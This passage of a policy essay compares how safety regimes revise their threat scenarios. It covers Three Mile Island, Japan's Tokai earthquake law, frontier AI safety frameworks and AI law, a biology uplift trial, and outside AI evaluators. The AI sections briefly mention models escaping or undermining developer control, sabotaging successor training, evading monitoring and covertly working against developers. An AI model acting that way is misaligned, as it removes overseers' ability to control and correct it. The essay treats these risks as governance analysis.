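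President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission found in its October 1979 report that the people responsible for reactor safety had become preoccupied with large breaks and believed that if they could control those, they need not analyse lesser accidents. A large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, but a small one leaves much more to the operators, whom the regulators had largely neglected. The commission added that combinations of minor faults are far more likely than a huge break and deserved thorough study.

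The old reasoning was partly correct. The emergency pumps could have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running, so the equipment for a large break did protect against a small one. The operators' training did not, and the way the company tested it clearly shows scenario reuse. The training simulator could not reproduce a pressuriser level that rose while the reactor's pressure fell, so an operator could pass every exercise without having seen the situation at Davis-Besse. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident, but the company had not told its customers.

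### Training, operating experience and risk assessment

The NRC had the power to force changes at existing plants, and the AEC had used it often. By 1976 the small Humboldt Bay plant in California had received orders for 22 upgrades for problems common to several reactors and another 42 specific to its design. After the accident, the NRC kept other Babcock & Wilcox reactors closed until their owners had made urgent changes, and temporarily stopped issuing new operating licences.

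The most important change for operators was a new kind of emergency procedure. Under the old procedures, operators had to identify the accident before they could find the right instructions. The new ones started from symptoms, such as water too close to its boiling point, and told operators how to keep the core cool even if they did not know what had gone wrong. Under such a procedure, a wrong scenario does less harm. Utilities also gave operators more training, and later built simulators that copied their own control rooms. The effect on safety is harder to establish. The NRC's best estimates for the training programme were a 17 percent reduction in operator error and a 28 percent reduction in maintenance error, but these were judgements used to set priorities, not measurements.

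Kemeny's commission also wanted the industry to set its own standards of excellence. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident. The new institute inspects plants and circulates reports of problems at other plants. The NRC created an office to analyse operating experience and chose Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had warned about small breaks before the accident, as its first director.

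The NRC also began to calculate how close an incident had come to damaging a core. Its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* gives the example of an event rated 0.001, meaning it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Because someone has to rate even a strange incident, the regime considers it routinely, and an analyst does not have to persuade a manager that it matters. When researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied the method to incidents from the 1970s, the one at Davis-Besse was among the most serious.

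Probabilistic risk assessment took much longer to enter the rules. In 1988 the NRC asked the operator of every plant to look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and in 1995 it adopted a general policy of using the method in regulation. It still had to add the results to requirements written around particular accidents. The large pipe break remained in the design basis, and the pumps and tanks meant to handle it stayed in the plants.

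### Japan's law for a predicted earthquake

Japan's scenario also included how much time there would be to respond. Great earthquakes recur along the Nankai Trough. This undersea trench is about 800 kilometres long and lies where one of the earth's plates slides beneath another (Fortune, 2025). Earthquakes in 1944 and 1946 seemed to have released the strain along most of it, but not at its eastern end, off the Tokai region south-west of Tokyo. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that this part could break at any time.

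In April 1977, according to the Nippon Foundation, experts formed a working group on predicting a Tokai earthquake, and the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act became law in June 1978. In August 1979 the government designated six prefectures and 170 municipalities for special measures, and a permanent assessment council at the Japan Meteorological Agency replaced the working group.

The agency's scientists expected part of the fault to start slipping slowly before the main rupture. They looked for this "pre-slip" with strainmeters, which detect tiny deformations of the rock (Kamaya, 2019, *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake*). If several showed unusual readings, the council would meet to decide whether the earthquake was imminent. If so, the agency would inform the prime minister, who would call a cabinet meeting and issue a warning. Trains would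 stop, schools and many businesses would close, and people would leave dangerous stretches of coast. The procedure depended on signs clear enough to justify an alarm that the earthquake would strike within 72 hours (The Japan Times, 2017).

There was little evidence that such signs would appear. Surveyors had measured an unusual movement of the ground just before the 1944 earthquake, and the seismologist Robert Geller has argued that the theory behind the warnings arose from that single report (*Japanese Government Blinded To Quake Danger, Scientist Says*, International Business Times). In 1978 many seismologists elsewhere were also optimistic about prediction, so it was reasonable to research it. Parliament went much further by giving the prime minister a duty that could be carried out only if prediction worked.

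The law also tied money to the named earthquake. According to the outline published by Japanese Law Translation, it required the state to strengthen observation and surveying, and provided for subsidies to build urgently needed facilities in the designated areas. A separate finance act governed the subsidies. The weather agency had instruments to maintain, the council had readings to assess, and the prefectures had construction projects to finish. For decades, on the annual Disaster Prevention Day, ministers rehearsed the sequence from abnormal readings to the prime minister's warning. The drill showed whether they could carry out the procedure, but because the organisers supplied the readings, it was no evidence that abnormal readings would precede a real earthquake.

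### Earthquakes in other places

On 17 January 1995 an earthquake killed more than 6,400 people in and around Kobe, far west of Tokai and outside the designated area. The government responded by replacing its headquarters for promoting earthquake prediction with one for promoting earthquake research. A 2002 assessment by the new headquarters later challenged the tsunami height assumed at Fukushima. In 1997 an official review admitted that practical prediction was difficult, but the Tokai warning system survived as an exception.

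Supporters of the Tokai law had an argument for keeping it after the Kobe earthquake. That earthquake came from a fault beneath the land, and nobody had claimed to be able to predict it. It was strong evidence that Japan had paid too little attention to other regions, but weaker evidence about whether pre-slip would precede a rupture at Tokai. The magnitude 9 earthquake of 11 March 2011 was much more direct evidence on that question, because it occurred on a plate boundary, where a Tokai rupture would also occur. Instruments did not detect the expected kind of pre-slip just before the 2011 earthquake, although most of them were on land and far from the fault.

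A month later, in the Nature article *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (2011), Geller called on Japan to abandon both the Tokai system and its methods of long-term forecasting. According to AFP's *Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake* (2011), he wanted the government to repeal the 1978 law, which he blamed for complacency among established scientists, and to admit that earthquakes cannot be predicted. In later slides, Geller compares the official hazard map with the earthquakes since 1979. The areas rated most dangerous had been quiet, while Kobe, the north-east coast and, in 2016, Kumamoto had suffered great damage despite not being rated highly dangerous.

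The map comparison is not decisive. Large parts of Japan have a lower rating, so some destructive earthquakes should occur there even if the ratings are right, and forty years is a short test for faults that may break once a century. Geller's case against short-term prediction does not depend on the map. A system designed to stop trains and close schools needs a sign that regularly comes before great earthquakes and rarely appears otherwise, and no one had found one.

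A government panel said in 2013 that highly reliable prediction was difficult, but the law remained in use. In 2016 the cabinet was planning to extend it from Tokai to the whole Nankai Trough, which an editorial in The Japan Times (2016) criticized. The plan led to another review, and in August 2017 a committee of the Central Disaster Management Council, the government's main disaster policy body, concluded that the time, place and size of the earthquake were difficult to predict with high certainty. An editorial in The Japan Times (2017) called this a step in the right direction, citing the Kobe, 2011 and Kumamoto earthquakes as evidence.

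### Advisories and revised probabilities

Ohtani and Tanihara (2023), in *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough*, describe the change as a shift from "deterministic" prediction to "uncertain" information. Since November 2017, the weather agency has told the public when a great earthquake seems more likely than usual, without claiming one is about to happen.

One reason for this is that these earthquakes sometimes come in pairs. Japan's Cabinet Office cites the earthquakes of 1944 and 1946 and the two in 1854. If part of the trough breaks again, the authorities can ask people along the rest of the coast to evacuate or prepare. For smaller signs, such as an earthquake of about magnitude 7 in the area, the agency issues a milder advisory, under which people should check their supplies and escape routes for a week and otherwise live normally.

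It issued the first such advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Some beaches closed, trains slowed on parts of the coast, and the prime minister cancelled a trip abroad. The week passed without a great earthquake. Worldwide, an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more had followed within a week in 6 of 1,437 comparable cases, or about 0.4 percent. If the chance of a great earthquake over thirty years is 80 percent and spread evenly, the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.1 percent. Officials were asking the public to respond to a risk that was several times higher than usual but still very low, so one quiet week cannot show whether they had estimated it correctly.

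One problem with the thirty-year figure is that it rose with every year that passed without a megaquake. The government's Earthquake Research Committee recalculates it every January to allow for the time that has passed, according to Kyodo News' *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (2025). Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025) traces the figure's rise from 60–70 percent in 2013 to about 80 percent in January 2025.

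The calculation relied on old measurements from a harbour at Muroto, on the island of Shikoku. The land there rises in a great earthquake and then slowly sinks. In the model, a larger rise means a longer wait for the next earthquake. The land rose about 1.15 metres in 1946. If it sinks 13 millimetres a year, it will lose that height in 88 years, which puts the next earthquake around 2034. At 11 millimetres a year, it will take 105 years, until about 2051. The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports critics' objections that the historical records were ambiguous and that building work might have altered the ground.

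In September 2025 the committee accepted that the data were unreliable and widened the estimate to 60 to 94.5 percent or more, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). It also published a range of 20 to 50 percent, using the method it applies to other regions. Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) notes that the committee had never published two probabilities side by side, and that both fall in its highest risk category. Tokyo Weekender reported that the mayor of Shizuoka, the main city in the old Tokai zone, called the gap "extremely confusing".

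Minutes obtained by the journalist Keiichi Ozawa show that seismologists wanted to publish a lower estimate as early as 2013. Disaster-prevention specialists objected, partly because a lower number might make it harder to obtain money. Budgets tied to a named threat create the same pressure to protect funding, and in Japan that pressure outlasted the belief that earthquakes could be predicted.

### Whether the Tokai law did some good

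A prefecture that expects a great earthquake has reason to strengthen schools, build seawalls and mark escape routes, which all help even if the warning never comes. A defence of earthquake advisories in The Japan Times (2018) acknowledges scientists' heavy criticism of the law, but points to the response planning that prefectures and towns in the region had done under it. Intense fear of an earthquake can also win support for expensive building work. Government Technology's *Is Japan Becoming Distracted When It Comes to the ‘Big One?’* illustrates that fear with the story of a man who took a job with Shizuoka's government in 1983 and got a send-off so sombre that he felt he might never see home again.

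Shizuoka probably became better prepared than it would have been otherwise. When a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck the bay beside it in 2009, one person died. But that earthquake was far smaller than the one in the plan, so it was only a weak test of the preparations.

The government could have paid for these benefits, such as stronger schools, because a great earthquake was possible, without promising a three-day warning. The promise may have made the spending easier to justify, which is the best argument for the law. The law mainly harmed other regions, where people could take the focus on Tokai as a sign that they were fairly safe. Many residents of Kobe had believed that large earthquakes did not happen there.

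### How the two scenarios came to change

American regulators had good reason in 1975 to look beyond large pipe breaks, but they did not change course until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Instructions to operators changed within weeks of the accident, while risk assessment became general policy only in the 1990s. Japan kept its warning system for 39 years after passing the Tokai earthquake law, including 22 years after the Kobe earthquake and six after the 2011 earthquake.

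Both regimes changed after disasters, but the disasters were different kinds of evidence. At Three Mile Island, the kind of accident that the regime had neglected happened in a reactor it regulated, and investigators could trace the operators' mistake to their training. The Tokai earthquake never came, so the prediction system was never tested against it. The system's supporters could say that the danger had grown with each quiet year, and that each earthquake elsewhere was a different problem.

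The NRC could order companies to change their plants, and a presidential commission put pressure on the NRC. In Japan, the government was judging its own system. Geller published his objections in a leading journal but had no power to make the cabinet respond. The government decided to change its scenario only when its own experts reviewed a plan to expand the system.

Officials in both countries also had a replacement for the old scenario. The NRC could turn to a method that had been available since 1975, and Japan's weather agency kept its instruments and experts and gave them a less ambitious task. This probably made the change easier to accept, since few people lost their work. It also left much of the old regime in place. The Japanese government did not repeal the 1978 law when it stopped relying on prediction, and Geller complains that it abandoned prediction only in practice and has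 never said so clearly. Regular monitoring also continued, and the Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Seismic Activities for September 2025* (2025) reports no unusual change around the Nankai Trough.

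## The threat lists in AI developers' safety frameworks and in AI law

Japan relied on its earthquake-warning law for 39 years before giving up the scenario behind it. AI companies began writing rules for dangerous models only in 2023 and have already revised them many times. These rules still resemble the older regimes in that each set contains a list of threats, which determines what the company tests for.

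Such a set of rules is called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks.

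The main component of a developer's safety framework is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

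Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. A model that crosses the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that crosses the Critical threshold needs them even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards.

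### The scenario behind the thresholds

None of the three companies names a founding scenario, so readers have to infer one from the texts. The most natural reading is that a company builds one model and checks it for dangerous abilities in listed domains before public release. The main danger in this scenario is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computers.

Much of the procedure fits this reading. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". For misuse, the company requires its special deployment safeguards only for external releases, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by its own staff. The technology of the time also explains the emphasis on release. Language models in September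 2023 were essentially chat interfaces, as Anthropic (2026) recalls in a post about its own policy.

The first threat lists from Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered more than misuse. The first version of Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Google DeepMind's list of May 2024 covered autonomy and machine-learning research as well as biology and cyber attack, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

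The current texts fit the reading even less well. OpenAI's rules also cover important AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that it uses only internally. Once a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against the model itself before using it internally on a large scale. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI systems that the company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, for example by manipulating how it trains their successors. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones every three to six months, instead of relying only on a check at each release.

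So the scenario of a person misusing a released model fits the companies' testing better than it fits the full range of threats they fear. This founding scenario is looser than TEPCO's tsunami height, and the companies have already added to it without waiting for a catastrophe.

### How the three lists differ

The table compares the frameworks by the date of the version used. OpenAI was still applying the thresholds of April 2025 in August 2026.

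| Threat | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Critical level, with a lower "tracked" level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyber attack | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold | Critical level |
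| AI that speeds up AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| AI that escapes or undermines control | Under research | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Excluded | No threshold | Critical level, marked exploratory |

A company can address a threat without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic says that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority, and that its usage rules and other research deal with further concerns. Still, companies that build similar products differ widely in which threats have thresholds. The risk of cyber attack can stop development at OpenAI but has no separate threshold in Anthropic's policy.

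OpenAI explains its choice of threats most fully. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A drawback of the measurability criterion is that a threat can stay off the main list simply because there is no good test for it. OFHEO similarly left new loans out of its stress test because nobody had a reliable model of how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would lend in a depression. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by promising to develop threat models and tests for the threats in its "Research Categories". It moved nuclear weapons and self-replication into this group in April 2025, saying that nuclear weapons work requires classified information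 and that the threat models for self-replication were not yet mature.

Of the three companies, Anthropic has revised its framework most often, with nine versions in under three years. Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. Its April 2026 version added tracked levels for significant but less than severe harm. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the company's only version without a press release. The company described it in an addition to its September 2025 announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

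### Persuasion

The companies disagree most openly about persuasion. Until April 2025, OpenAI tested its models for the ability to change people's beliefs. It then stopped, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in this area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's stated reason was that many of the dangers of AI persuasion needed solutions at the level of society, such as labelling where online content came from, and did not meet its definition of severe harm. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the revised framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven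 Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks and that its list of changes was incomplete.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company defined this as misusing a model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this, some with human participants. However, Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and argues that the harm would develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

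*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is good evidence that researchers can measure AI persuasion and that it can exceed what skilled people achieve. The study does not show harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and raising money for charity is very different from swinging an election. It therefore weakens any argument that the ability is too vague or too feeble to test, but does not refute OpenAI's argument about severity.

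The latest OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts compared here predate the study, so they cannot show how either company treated it. Anthropic revised its policy about three weeks after the study appeared, and none of the five changes it listed concerned persuasion. Three weeks is too short a time for that omission to count as dismissing outlier evidence, but all three companies now have a reason to look at persuasion risks again.

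### How the lists entered the law

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026 because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, is designed to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

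The EU Code specifies these four risks, but companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. That duty is the Code's main protection against a fixed scenario, because a signatory cannot treat the four risks as a complete list. The duty is harder to enforce than the list, because an official can check whether a company tested its model for cyber attack risks, but will find it difficult to prove that the company should have thought of a danger nobody had named.

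SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out manipulation and covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

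New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, listed similar threats but set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The legal threshold is much lower than OpenAI's own, by a factor of at least 100 for financial damage. But OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how a company can comply with a legal category without developing it very far. Its new document has three tiers of ability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring could well work better, since an influence campaign involves many accounts and messages that a test of the model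 alone would miss. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Company lists are much easier to change than laws, and no outsider can veto a change at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and its own advisory group approves the threat models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. Anthropic sets no fixed interval for reviews. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and its corporate governance bodies approve changes.

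The European Commission's AI Office can encourage and help with a revision of the EU Code when it thinks one is appropriate. In California and New York, statutes define the harms, so changing the definitions takes a new act, as changing much of OFHEO's stress test would have. SB 53 requires companies to review their own frameworks every year. From 2027, a state department must also each year recommend updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but it has no such duty for the list of threats, which is the part of the law most likely to go out of date.

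Developers influenced these laws, mostly by setting an example. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform all three. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Independent experts drafted the EU Code and consulted developers along with many others. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 before it became law.

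This resembles the way Japan's regulator adopted a tsunami standard that the electric companies had helped to shape. It creates some risk of co-dependence, because a government that asks companies to write their own frameworks will learn mainly about the dangers the companies have chosen to study. But the laws did differ from the companies' lists. The final EU Code, published on 10 July 2025, still included manipulation, nearly three months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. California set a far lower threshold for harm than OpenAI had.

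### The biological scenario and the laboratory trial

Every list in the table includes biological weapons, and the threshold that companies have discussed most is whether a model can help a novice make them. Until recently, the evidence came mainly from written tests about laboratory work. A model can do well on these tests without being much use to someone with no laboratory experience.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

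Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent), and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

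The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI tripled the odds of success, and a 36 percent chance if AI doubled them.

Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds or had no effect. A trial like this one would find no significant result 27 percent of the time if AI tripled the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if it had no effect. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability of a tripling should therefore fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95)). If the reader were instead comparing a doubling with no effect, the probability of a doubling would fall only to about 40 percent. The trial is fairly good evidence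 against a very large effect from those models, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models and more skilled users might do better. A real attempt would be harder in one respect, since the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over it.

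No company has said that it moved a threshold because of the trial. Anthropic, which supported the research, called the results ambiguous six days after the paper's date and kept its safeguards. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). That threshold concerns well-funded teams, which the trial did not study. Google DeepMind added a tracked level in April that extended its rules to less severe chemical and biological attacks.

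Keeping the safeguards was reasonable. Anthropic had introduced them as a precaution in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk was low, and removing them by mistake could do far more harm than keeping them. Anthropic also gave its reasons publicly, unlike Japan's nuclear regulator, which kept no record of its evaluation.

Anthropic says that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This will probably be true of every trial. A positive result would still count, because later models would presumably be at least as helpful, but a company could always dismiss a negative result as out of date. Trials could then confirm the scenario but almost never refute it. Developers could avoid this by stating before a trial what result would lead them to relax a safeguard, and by repeating the trial with newer models.

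### Thresholds that move

The older regimes were slow to change their scenarios. The concern with Anthropic's policy is that it may be too easy to change, because the company can rewrite the thresholds it has to meet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, but adds that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

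The same rewrite replaced lists of required controls with a demand for strong arguments that a system is safe. The change makes the policy easier to adapt to an unexpected danger but harder for outsiders to check.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The current threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that suggests further acceleration.

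In July 2026 Anthropic clarified the second test. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its old speed, the threshold is not crossed, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

The argument is coherent, and there is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid its own rules. But other duties depend on the same threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed that threshold, and its promises to delay development apply to the same class of models. A narrower definition therefore postpones those duties too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review earlier, but this only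 partly solves the problem.

### The case for a list and the case against

A company that writes a threat list has to decide in advance what would alarm it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without a written threshold, its staff would first have had to agree on what counted as critical. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. A short list also keeps effort on the gravest harms, which is the reason OpenAI gives for setting a high bar.

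One objection is that the lists rest on speculation. Nobody has yet used an AI model to cause a biological catastrophe, and Hong and colleagues observe that policy discussions have relied mainly on theoretical projections. That is a good reason to run more trials, but it does little to justify waiting, because a regime that prepares only for disasters that have already happened will repeat the mistake TEPCO made when it set its first tsunami height.

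The omissions are a more serious problem. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and OpenAI's criteria favour harm that is immediate or irreversible. A model that slightly distorted the beliefs of millions of people over several years might not meet either standard. Google DeepMind does list manipulation, but it treats the slow pace of the harm as a reason for lighter security. Slow harm gives people time to respond only if someone is measuring it.

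Separate thresholds can also miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities. A model might fall just short of the threshold in each of two domains and still be dangerous because it can use abilities from both together. OpenAI recognises one such case, warning that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring and so weaken safeguards against every other risk.

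Developers have done more to correct the omission of harm inside the company than any other omission from their threat lists. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Even so, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, only for external release and for internal uses that the company itself considers high-risk.

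## AI evaluators and government institutes: access, staff, mandates and money

Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous models, so someone else has to check whether a model has crossed one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI agents can do by themselves and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and a third evaluator, Irregular, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work.

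All five rely on developers for access to unreleased models. The developers need them too, because a company's own assurances about a dangerous product convince few people. This exchange could lead to co-dependence, but it does not show that anyone's judgement has suffered.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR gets its money from foundations, individual donors and a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. But the companies give it a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. If they stopped, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less research. AISI also donates to METR, so the two are not wholly separate sources of advice.

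Refusing payment makes hiring harder. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train a model. METR therefore needs people who could otherwise work for the developers, and has to compete with the developers on pay.

Apollo Research charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as they would in an established industry. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. Apollo has also received philanthropic money, including $2,178,700 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026 Apollo announced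 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that may also make a profit.

Apollo's rules prevent a client from paying more for a favourable result, but a client who dislikes one report can still hire someone else for the next. Any evaluator that depends on fees faces this risk.

Irregular has the closest commercial ties of the three. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, mainly from venture capital firms, and had reached millions of dollars in annual revenue. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that it had contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic and also had government clients. These sources document Irregular's commercial dependence, but they do not show that it has changed a finding to please a customer.

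A subtler problem arises if a company and its government checker use the same method. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, written by one of the firm's investors, mentions that Anthropic and the British government both use SOLVE, Irregular's system for scoring how hard computer-security tasks are. A common scale makes results easier to compare, but if the scale is wrong, both will make the same mistake and their agreement will look like confirmation.

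The question of who pays evaluators arises most directly in Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture was the first evaluator Anthropic named for a new programme that places outsiders inside the company, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays for the work itself but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

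Accenture is too large to depend on one evaluation fee. The joint business group it has run with Anthropic since December 2025 matters more. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses that partnership alongside an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet Anthropic's standard without meeting the one in the letter.

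### What evaluators may see and publish

For years developers granted access informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had tried out informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal commitments of access from them. The work was also secretive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use a code name for it. These rules protect trade secrets, but outsiders may never learn that a test took place.

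In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The promises responded to a weakness in earlier testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks, because the model might already have escaped control inside the company or tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone.

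Negotiating the terms was difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. The table shows the terms of four of the resulting arrangements.

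| Evaluator and developer | Extent of the work | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
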